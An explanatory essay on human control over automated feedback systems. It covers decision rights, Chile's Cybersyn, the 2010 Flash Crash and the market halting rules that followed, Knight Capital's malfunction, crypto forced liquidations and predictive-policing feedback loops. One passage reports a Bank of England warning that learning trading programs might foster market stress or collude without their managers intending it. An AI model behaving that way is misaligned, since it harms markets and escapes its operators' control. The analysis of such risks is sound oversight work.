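# Human control over decisions made by automated feedback systems

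## Feedback loops, decision rights and what it takes to be in control

An automated feedback system measures some part of the world, picks a response, carries it out and measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a trading program does it with share prices. Most such systems run through many rounds without asking anybody, which is usually why people install them. To judge how much control people have, it helps to ask whether they still decide what the system is for and what it does in a particular case, and whether anyone can stop it. Asking whether a human is "involved" rarely helps, because somebody always is. Much of the vocabulary for describing this control comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener helped to found in the 1940s. The rest comes from philosophers who work on responsibility.

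### How a feedback loop works

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts, and its action changes what it senses next. A heater controlled by a thermostat is part of a loop, because its heat changes the temperature the thermostat measures next. A heater on a timer also warms the room, but there is no loop because the timer doesn't respond to the room's temperature.

Suppose the room is at 16 °C and the target is 20 °C. Each round, the controller reads the temperature and corrects half of the error. The room goes to 18, then 19, then 19.5. This is negative feedback: the response pushes against the deviation, and the deviation shrinks. ("Negative" is about direction and carries no criticism.)

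Gain is the size of the response per unit of what the system senses. In the example it is 0.5, because an error of four degrees produces a correction of two. If the gain is *g*, each round multiplies the error by (1 − *g*), so the loop settles for any gain between 0 and 2. Above 2, every correction overshoots by more than the original error.

Delay is the time between a change in the world and the response to it. It can stop a loop from settling even when the gain would otherwise be fine. With current readings, a gain of 1 brings the room to 20 °C in one round. If each reading is one round old, the same gain makes the room's temperature swing between 16 and 24 °C indefinitely, because the controller keeps correcting errors that no longer exist.

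| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5, fresh reading | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 | 19.75 | 19.9 |
| Gain 2.5, fresh reading | 16 | 26 | 11 | 33.5 | −0.25 | 50.4 |
| Gain 1, reading one round old | 16 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Gain 0.5, reading one round old | 16 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 20.5 |

The last row has a practical moral: a controller with stale information should act more gently.

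In positive feedback, the response pushes in the same direction as the deviation. The usual example is a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. If each pass returns 1.2 units of sound for every unit that went in, a sound of 1 unit grows to 1.44 after two passes and about 6.2 after ten, and the loudspeaker howls. At 0.8 units per pass, the sound dies away. The howl can occur even if nobody wants it and every component works as designed.

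### Five decision rights, and a Chilean example

Somebody holds each of the following rights over a loop, or nobody does. An office thermostat is enough to tell them apart.

1. The right to set the system's goal. The building manager chooses 20 °C.
2. The right to take the single decision. The thermostat switches the heating on at 6:40 this morning.
3. The right to override or halt it. Someone on the third floor can reach the off switch.
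4. The right to change or retire the system. The landlord can rip it out.
5. The right, for those affected, to contest a decision or leave. The people at the cold desks can complain and get an answer, or move.

People care more about who holds which decision rights in a national economy than in an office. Chile tried to build a feedback system for its economy between 1971 and 1973, when Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry faster than it could learn to manage it. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. That July Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO, had written for help to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to running companies. The historian Eden Medina describes the system that Beer and a small Chilean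 team put together in *Project Cybersyn*. The team had time on one mainframe computer, which they linked to the factories by telex, a network of machines that send typed messages over telephone lines. The state telecommunications company happened to have 400 telex machines in storage. A program called Cyberstride checked the incoming production figures. The plan also included an economic simulator and an operations room where officials would review the results and make decisions.

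Suppose a cement plant that normally runs at 85 to 95 per cent of its capacity reports 70 one day. That could be a temporary dip, a lasting drop or the start of a trend. Cyberstride used Bayesian forecasting to weigh these explanations, and revised the weights as more figures arrived. If the change looked real, Beer's design sent an alert first to the plant, which had a fixed time to solve the problem. The alert went to the committee for that branch of industry only if that time ran out, and later, if necessary, to CORFO.

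The five rights were held by different parties. The government set the overall goal of higher production. The goals that mattered day to day were each plant's indicators and their acceptable ranges. Espejo, who worked on the project at CORFO, writes in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that industrial engineers agreed the indicators with managers and workers. The software decided only whether a number was unusual enough to report. The plant decided how to respond until its time ran out, when the right to override passed to a higher level. CORFO could change or scrap the whole system. The right to contest was the weakest. Beer urged that workers should control the use of the system and model their own factories, because he thought nobody knew a plant better, but he was still arguing for this when the coup of September 1973 ended the project.

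Delay was also a problem. Espejo recalls that data arrived a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". If the figures were three days old, a plant that fixed a fault in two days would hear about it from Santiago after the repair. This is a decent engineering argument for letting the factory act first, separate from the political one.

The first Cyberstride results, in March 1972, came from a temporary version, and the permanent one required a study of every nationalised enterprise. The real test came in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike meant to stop the economy. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to send fuel, raw materials and trucks where they were most needed. Beer put the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Medina credits the network with helping the government to survive the strike. A more sceptical note on the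 site Bactra, also titled *Project Cybersyn*, points out that this work involved neither Cyberstride nor the operations room, and adds that telegrams would have done as well. The two accounts are compatible. A message network with people deciding at the centre worked under pressure, but the rule that gave factories the first try has no comparable record.

The main charge against the project was that it would increase government control. Chilean opposition critics called it a new form of surveillance that would also lead to abuse. Decades later, Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) described its purpose as letting powerful men decide about production, labour and transport in real time. Beer, by contrast, said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", and Allende had also insisted on a decentralised, anti-bureaucratic system with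 worker participation. Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014) retells a story, based largely on Beer's recollection, in which Beer explained his five-level model of an organisation to Allende. When Beer reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said that this, at last, was the people.

Both sides could be right, because whether Cybersyn spread power or concentrated it depended on a few settings and on who could change them. The most important setting was how long a plant had to deal with a problem before it was passed to higher management. A minister who cut that time from a week to an hour would have centralised management without changing the network or the software. The strike is weak evidence for the critics. Once the government was in trouble, it did run the network from the centre, but it was responding to an emergency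 and managing trucks rather than factories.

### What being in control requires

A person can hold all five rights over a system and still not get what they want from it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as choosing goals that are "plausibly" within reach and would not come about anyway, and then achieving them "reliably", or "set and get goals" for short. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a person who plans to win an honest lottery is not in control of their finances. The definition does not mention control *over* anything. In the paper's example, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook stays hungry. People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

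The first of the four requirements they list is the ability to set and reset goals. Their example of failure is a tourist who finds the road to the airport closed, refuses to take another route, and so loses the whole holiday over its smallest part.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, any of which can fail. A bus company that reviews its routes using data from its timetable app will cut services that elderly passengers use, because many of them never appear in the data. The failure here is in sensing, and the company's decisions may be sensible given the data it has.

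The third requirement is requisite variety, which means that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must counter. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published the principle in 1956. Suppose twelve different disturbances can hit a system, and under any one response they would lead to twelve different outcomes. A controller with three responses can at best reduce those outcomes to four (12 ÷ 3). To hold the system to the one desired outcome, it needs twelve responses. A heater too weak for a blizzard doesn't meet the requirement, and neither does a powerful heater that its owner has capped to save fuel. Chin and colleagues separate the two cases by distinguishing intrinsic variety, which is what a system *can* do, from effective variety, which is what it *will* do. Only effective variety counts toward the requirement. Responses must also come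 in time, since a guard who passes a door every three minutes may leave an intruder alone with it for two and a half.

Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for parcels delivered, and measures delivery by barcode scans at the address. A driver who scans a parcel at the door and then keeps it still earns the bonus. The driver is in control here but the company is not, which is why the paper insists on always asking who is in control, and at what level.

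The last two requirements are in tension, because rules that keep drivers in line also stop them from improvising when a road floods. Cybersyn's fixed time was one way to balance them. It let each plant respond in its own way but limited how long a plant could go wrong before someone else stepped in.

Some social theorists would reject the whole scheme. Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, never command it, so control over politics or public debate is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods these critics recommend, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, look a lot like indirect control. That seems right, and it means that much of the dispute is about wording.

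A more awkward problem is that the paper lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausibly" and "reliably". People whose ambitions shrink until they want only what a system already delivers would fully pass the test. The paper partly answers this with what it calls goal shift, the gradual replacement of one set of aims by another, as when researchers drift from publishing good work to publishing a lot of it. But calling such a shift a loss requires a standard for better and worse goals, and set-and-get does not supply one.

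### Meaningful human control

Set-and-get also doesn't require anyone to answer for the result, so a firm can get exactly what it wants from a machine while no one in the firm is responsible for what the machine does. Arms-control campaigners ran into this problem early, and one group, Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a precise meaning in 2018. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces their account to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory into two conditions on a system that includes both people and machines.

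Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A self-driving van fails this condition if it drives past a school at the speed limit at closing time, when the pavement is full of children. Everyone involved has a reason for the van to slow down, but nothing in the van responds to that reason.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise that they may have to answer for its effects. Tracing fails if the engineer knows about the van's blind spots but thinks safety is the fleet manager's job, and the fleet manager doesn't know about the blind spots.

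Neither condition requires a stop switch. An operator with her finger on one adds little if she does not know what the van cannot detect, while a well-designed van might meet both conditions with nobody watching it at that moment. This is the account's chief merit, but it also makes the account hard to use. Liu and Xu concede that the idea still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. A court can check whether a switch existed far more easily than it can settle whether a system "responded to the relevant reasons".

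Organisations give people one of three jobs, each with different decision rights. An approver has the right to accept or reject each decision before it takes effect. A supervisor lets the system run and has the right to override it in exceptional cases. An objective-setter has the right to choose the system's goals and limits, but not to decide individual cases.

The number of cases and the time each takes often determine which job is possible. Reading 2,000 cases a day, the volume of the Chilean telex traffic, at two minutes each would take nearly 67 hours, or more than eight people working full eight-hour shifts. In practice approvers hurry, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. If a filter passes on only one case in a hundred, a single supervisor can deal with the day's twenty in forty minutes. But she sees only the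 cases it passes on, so whoever sets the filter's threshold has much of the power.

Liu and Xu would match the AI's role to the risk. AI could handle data entry alone and propose content moderation decisions under human supervision, while a person would make the final decision for surgical robots or weapons. This is a sensible starting point, but it classifies decisions one at a time, and in a feedback loop individually trivial decisions can have a significant combined effect.

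### Wiener's warning about speed

Approving and supervising both require enough time to say no, and Wiener doubted that people would always have it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers. He took little comfort in the fact that people could in principle understand and correct such a machine, because understanding takes time and the correction may come too late, just as a driver may see a wall and know how to avoid it but still hit it.

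This is the problem of delay again, with the human as the slow component. Wiener worried about fast machines whose actions nobody can undo. If people cannot usefully interfere once a machine has started, he concluded, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. His paper gives the example of a machine trained on war games. If the rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns.

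The argument is conditional, so people can sometimes avoid its conclusion by slowing a machine down or making its actions reversible. Stock exchanges do the first to a limited extent when they halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. Where neither is possible, control depends entirely on the objective-setter, who has to get the goal right beforehand or at least be able to change it later.

### Entrenchment and path dependence

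The ability to change a feedback loop later can weaken through entrenchment, which happens when the loop's own operation makes its present settings or controllers harder to change. The staff who knew the old method retire. Years of records exist only in the system's own categories, so any rival looks worse for lack of data. Whoever runs the loop learns things that nobody else is in a position to learn. The right to change or retire the system remains, but it becomes harder to use, sometimes so hard that nobody uses it. Cybersyn is not an example of entrenchment. The project was less than two years old and unfinished when the army took power, and it ended with the government that had commissioned it.

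Path dependence is different, though the two often occur together. A process is path dependent when its end state depends on where it started, so undoing the first step may not undo its effects. For example, a purchasing program might give each order to whichever of two equally good suppliers has more past deliveries on record, with a coin toss deciding the first order. After fifty orders, one supplier has 50 deliveries and the other has none. If someone then discovers that the coin was biased and removes the first order from the records, the same supplier still leads 49 to 0 and gets the next order.

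## Automated share trading and the rules that stop it

Programs send most of the orders on American stock exchanges, too quickly for anyone to approve each one. People have largely given up control over individual orders, but they still decide in advance when trading must stop. Many of the current rules for halting trading were made in response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

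The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. The staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published a joint report that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's account at length in *The Flash Crash*.

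At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or duration.

Buyers were already scarce. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, which described the investigation from the SEC's side, Gregg Berman (2010) reported that waiting buy orders would have absorbed about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later.

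The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon wanted to sell, often to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Both markets dropped about 5 per cent in five minutes.

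At 2:45:28 that afternoon, the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds without anyone deciding to pause it. The pause was triggered because a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level, was about to push the price beyond a preset range. Traders could still enter or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new price. The price then steadied and began to rise.

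Individual shares traded at their strangest prices after the pause. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, notes that Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15 and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent 39 seconds later, while the futures were already climbing. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had slowed trading in these shares under its own rules, but orders went to other exchanges.

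Berman's colleagues asked trading firms why they hadn't bought. Many had their own automatic pauses, which started when prices moved too fast or losses reached a limit. Their staff could not tell whether the prices were real or the result of a data fault, and preferred to wait in either case. At one point Procter & Gamble shares were down 23 per cent, and there was too little buying to stop them from falling to 36 per cent down a minute later. Each pause was prudent for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers, which pushed prices down further and set off more pauses.

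By 3:08 most prices had recovered. More than 20,000 trades had taken place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled trades beyond that threshold, in what the SEC understood to be 286 securities. This override came after the event and was rough. An investor who sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price got nothing back. Someone who bought at 61 per cent below and quickly resold at 40 per cent below could have the purchase cancelled and still have to deliver the shares.

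### How a cautious instruction can speed itself up

The program's own sales were part of the volume it measured, so its selling could lead it to sell more. This made tying sales to volume less cautious than it looks, even though a busy market can usually absorb more. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times over the next minute, counting the program's own sale. Those trades add *k* contracts to the volume, which adds 0.09 × *k* contracts to the program's next sales. If *k* exceeds about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), each round of sales is larger than the last. If the program starts by selling 1,000 contracts, the sales that result from its own activity are as follows.

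| Times each contract changes hands | First minute | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 450 | 203 | 91 | 41 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 990 | 980 | 970 | 961 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,823 | 2,460 | 3,322 |

This is an illustration, and the true *k* must have varied from second to second. Other people's trading also adds to the volume, so the program keeps selling even when the extra trading set off by its own sales dies away. That extra trading still speeds up the program's selling when *k* is below the threshold. At *k* = 5, the program eventually sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would if it left its own effect out of the count.

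Kirilenko and colleagues' figures show that the instruction was badly suited to the day. Over the previous three days the E-mini market averaged about 2.4 million contracts a day, or roughly 5,900 a minute during the hours they studied. At 9 per cent of that volume, selling 75,000 contracts would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes, but on 6 May it took nineteen minutes. The whole day was unusually busy, so the program can't have generated all the extra volume itself, but a simple limit on contracts per minute would have slowed its selling wherever the volume came from.

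### The dispute over causes

Some critics thought the regulators had blamed the wrong party. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program was an unlikely culprit because it waited for buyers to come and never sent orders that would trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who examined the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. This refutes Nanex's claim about the orders, but some doubts about the program's role remain.

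The timing of the sales is a better objection, because about half of the contracts were sold after 2:45, when the price was already recovering. Berman conceded that the individual sales did not match all the price moves. He answered that the order had changed how other traders behaved, and that this change took a few minutes to spread through the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined that behaviour using records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how often they traded and how few contracts they held. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even with the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, so these firms had no prospect of absorbing an order for 75,000.

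They also compared second-by-second changes in the fast traders' holdings with changes in price, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three days before. These traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively. Their normal trading gave little protection against a large fall.

The paper is good evidence about capacity but weaker evidence about causes, since prices and holdings affect each other and its authors make no causal claim from the comparison. It is also not an independent check on the joint report, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors and the report drew on an early version of their analysis.

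In 2015 American authorities charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have helped to scare off buyers on 6 May, but he had used the same trick on many days without a crash.

I would be a mistake to wait for this dispute to end before designing a remedy.

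 A halting rule only has to detect that a price is moving too fast, whoever is moving it.

### Halting rules set in advance

Berman compared the firms' separate pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that nobody can see properly. From June 2010 the exchanges all paused trading in a large company's shares at the same time if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In April 2013 they began to replace these pauses with price bands, which NYSE's *LULD Plan* ("limit up-limit down") sets out.

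Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes. The usual band is 5 per cent, so nobody may trade below $95 or above $105. If the cheapest offer falls to $95, traders have fifteen seconds to take up the offers or withdraw them. Otherwise the share's home exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose a third of its value in a day, but not in a minute.

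A second set of rules halts trading across the whole market. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* announced revised market-wide halts alongside the bands in 2012. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for fifteen minutes, a 13 per cent fall does so again, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. Falls of 7 per cent halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

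The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits before they reach an exchange. Many firms and exchanges also have a kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones.

All these rules make people objective-setters, who choose the thresholds in advance, while markets are calm. Choosing well is difficult because narrowing a band to block absurd trades also makes it more likely to interrupt legitimate price changes. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the bands permanent and narrowed them for the first fifteen minutes of the trading day. Past data suggested that narrowing them could quadruple the number of times ordinary shares hit a limit. The exchanges expected fewer than that because they thought traders would adjust their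 quotes to the new band. The SEC accepted that testing this beforehand was impractical and asked for a report afterwards.

### Evidence for and against the halts

Most of the evidence for the bands comes from comparisons with the pauses they replaced. SEC economists found that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings, though the result depended on the method. The exchanges found fewer days on which a share had six or more cancelled trades. However, another SEC analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades among smaller companies' shares. The SEC suspected that faulty reference prices at the opening were the cause. A later amendment corrected these prices, and pauses fell afterwards.

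An older worry is that a limit on price falls can speed up the fall it is meant to stop. If traders expect a halt to prevent them from selling, they have a reason to sell before it comes, and their selling brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a model of it in 1994. The best-known example is from China, which introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016. On the fourth day, prices hit both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. Chinese shares were falling anyway, so the episode isn't conclusive evidence of the effect, but the thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

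In the United States, when a share reaches its price limit, the episode is over within five seconds more than 90 per cent of the time. Most episodes therefore don't turn into a rush to trade. The figure can't show whether the limit itself caused the price to move towards it.

A harder test came on Monday, 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after fears about China's economy had unsettled markets worldwide. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Bryan Harkins of the exchange operator Bats put the count at 1,529 in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp* (2016).

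*Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), prepared by consultants for the SEC, covers 462 exchange-traded funds. Ninety had at least one trading halt, fifty had more than four, and one had eleven. Halts affected 23 per cent of the least traded funds, compared with 2 per cent of the busiest.

The most telling comparison is between funds that tracked the S&P 500. Between two halts in trading of the iShares fund, the gap between its best buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its normal width. In two rival funds, the gap was about six times wider than usual, and prices stayed fairly close to the futures. The funds held the same shares, so company news can't explain the difference. However, poor trading may have caused the halts as well as resulted from them, and the consultants described their work as exploratory.

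Reopening at the wrong price after a pause can easily cause repeated halts. A fund worth $100 might reopen at $80 because few buyers have returned. With a 10 per cent band, its price can rise only to $88 before hitting the upper limit. If it pauses and reopens there, the next limit is $96.80, so the rule obstructs the recovery by halting the fund twice before it can return to $100. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a paper from ICI, the American fund industry's association, credited the bands with moderating the turmoil but criticised the lack of a common procedure for reopening.

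The market-wide halt failed to trigger for a different reason. The official S&P 500 used prices from each share's home exchange, and the NYSE opened many of its shares late. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of an SEC staff study, says that by 9:35 only 38 per cent of the index's NYSE-listed companies had opened there. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it showed a fall of 5.2 per cent, short of the 7 per cent needed for a halt. The largest fund tracking the index had by then fallen 7.8 per cent, so a person watching its price would have had better information than the automatic rule used.

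The exchanges fixed the reopening procedure in November 2017, more than two years later. Trading in a halted stock now can't resume until its home exchange has held an auction. If buy and sell orders don't match, the exchange extends the auction and accepts a wider range of prices. The exchanges reported that the new procedure worked in the volatile markets of February 2018, but they had not yet published an analysis of the data when the SEC made the bands permanent.

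### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Market-wide rules do little to protect a firm whose own program malfunctions while prices are normal. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a routine software update. A technician copied new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the signal that had activated the old function.

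That function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the part that kept count without retesting the rest. The eighth server therefore received no signal when an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails naming the disabled function, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not act on them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the software sending the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so anyone watching had to remember it.

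Knight had the authority to halt its own system but no procedure for doing so. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the system was live, and made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, far more than a kill switch tied to the $2 million limit would have cost. This was the SEC's first case under the market access rule, which had been in force for about a year when the failure happened. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that year, but it was defective.

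### Forced sales in crypto markets, October 2025

Crypto exchanges have no common halting rule, and their software can respond to a crash by trading more. Many exchanges let a customer take a $10,000 position with $1,000 of their own money. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the software sells the position shortly before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price and may trigger the sale of the next customer's position.

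On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Over the following day, the data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in forced closures of trading positions, the largest total it had recorded. The closures affected about 1.6 million traders.

Some exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, also used automatic deleveraging. When a failing position can't be sold at a price that covers its losses, and the exchange's reserve fund can't make up the difference, the software closes other customers' profitable positions. It usually starts with the customers who have the largest gains and the most borrowing. A trader who had bet on one coin falling to protect a holding in another could be left with the holding unprotected.

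This can reasonably be defended, because one customer's gain in these contracts is another's loss, so if the losers can't pay, the winners can't all collect. Exchanges also publish the rule beforehand. But the exchange writes and runs the rule, and benefits from it by staying solvent. The exchange's measurements can also be wrong. Binance later paid customers about $283 million after the prices of three tokens they had used as collateral collapsed on its platform.

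### Who holds the five rights

| Decision right | American shares | Crypto exchanges with automatic deleveraging |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Each firm or investor for its own program; nobody for the programs' combined effect | Traders for their own positions; the exchange for its closure software |
| Take the single decision | Mostly programs | Traders' programs and the exchange's software |
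| Override or halt | Automatic rules with thresholds set by people; brokers for their own orders; exchanges by cancelling trades | The exchange |
| Change or retire | Exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body propose, and the SEC approves | The exchange, subject to any local regulator |
| Contest or leave | Investors can seek cancellation of clear errors through a broker, or sell | Traders can complain to the exchange or close their positions, if its software has not already done so |

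The right to change the rules works unusually well in the share market. The bands were amended repeatedly during a six-year pilot, and the exchanges must now publish regular reports on how they perform. The right to contest is weaker. Fund managers and brokers can advise on the bands, but only the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body can vote. When the fund industry asked for seats on the operating committee, the SEC replied that the request was outside the scope of the amendment.

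Trading programs that learn their own strategies make it harder for people to keep control of the goal. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or might collude without their managers intending it. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests.

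Price bands work even when nobody knows why a program is selling, but they are less help in finding out who should answer for the sale. In 2010 the SEC took three months to assemble the share-trading data, and investigators could at least read the sell program's instruction to target 9 per cent of trading volume. A trained model may contain no such instruction, so a firm that wants to explain its trades afterwards has to keep records and test the model before it starts trading.

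## Police patrols sent where past records point

Police patrols can form a feedback loop that is much slower than a trading loop and has errors that are harder to see. When a trading loop goes wrong, somebody usually notices an absurd price within minutes. In policing, software forecasts where crime will happen, commanders send officers there, the officers record the crime they find, and the software uses those records to make its next forecast. Streets that nobody patrols produce few records, however much crime happens on them. A false belief about where crime is concentrated can therefore last for years, while new records appear to support it every day.

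### How the software picks a street

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method behind PredPol, for years the best-known product of this kind. It divides a city into squares 150 metres across. The expected crime rate in square *n* at time *t* is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes in that square. The first term, μ, is the square's long-run rate. The sum adds a temporary increase after each recorded crime, much as seismologists expect aftershocks after an earthquake. One crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω is the speed at which the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would at first add 0.02 crimes a day to the forecast, and the increase would halve about every seven days.

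The software re-estimated these quantities at four every morning from the past 365 days of records. At roll call, officers received a printed map of the twenty highest-ranked squares, and they spent any free time in those squares.

PredPol's founders called the formula race-neutral because it contains nothing about race, income or individuals. But it also leaves out where officers have been, so a square with no records gets the same forecast whether it is peaceful or the police never go there.

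Patrol locations skew the records more for crimes that police discover themselves than for crimes that victims report. Victims report most burglaries, so police usually record them whether or not a patrol was nearby. Hardly anyone reports their own drug possession, so police mostly record it where they look for it. Even if each drug record is accurate, the records together can give a misleading picture of where drug possession is most common.

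### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime because it can be estimated without police data. They created a simulated population of Oakland, California, that matched the census, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them.

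Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This result involves no feedback, because no officer acted on the flags and the algorithm reproduced bias that was already in the records.

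To add feedback, the researchers assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would record 20 per cent more crime there, and put the extra records into later forecasts. The predicted gap between flagged squares and the rest then grew wider than in the original run. The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism exists but, because the 20 per cent is assumed, poor evidence of how strong it is in a real city.

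Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests and did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest. She conceded the point about drug crime, but argued that even a representative set of records would become unrepresentative once police patrolled the forecast areas and found more crime there. The critics are right that the Oakland figures don't measure what PredPol did in any city. Lum's general argument still holds, but its strength depends on how much of the record comes from patrols.

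### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to an urn model, a standard device from probability theory. The urn holds one red ball for each recorded crime in district A and one black ball for each in district B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn.

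Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, so police have a 0.1 chance of finding a crime on each visit to either one, but the record starts at 60 to 40.

| Per day | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a visit finds a crime | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected new records | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Chance of keeping a record, with the correction | 0.4 | 0.6 |
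| Expected new records, with the correction | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Without the correction, new records arrive at 60 to 40, so the data keep showing a difference that doesn't exist. The split stays the same on average, but chance can move it, especially early on. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting record. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, district A's share usually ends up between 50 and 70 per cent. If they start with one record each, every final split is equally likely, so two identical districts could easily end at 90 to 10. Because the process is path dependent, collecting more data of the same kind will not correct the split.

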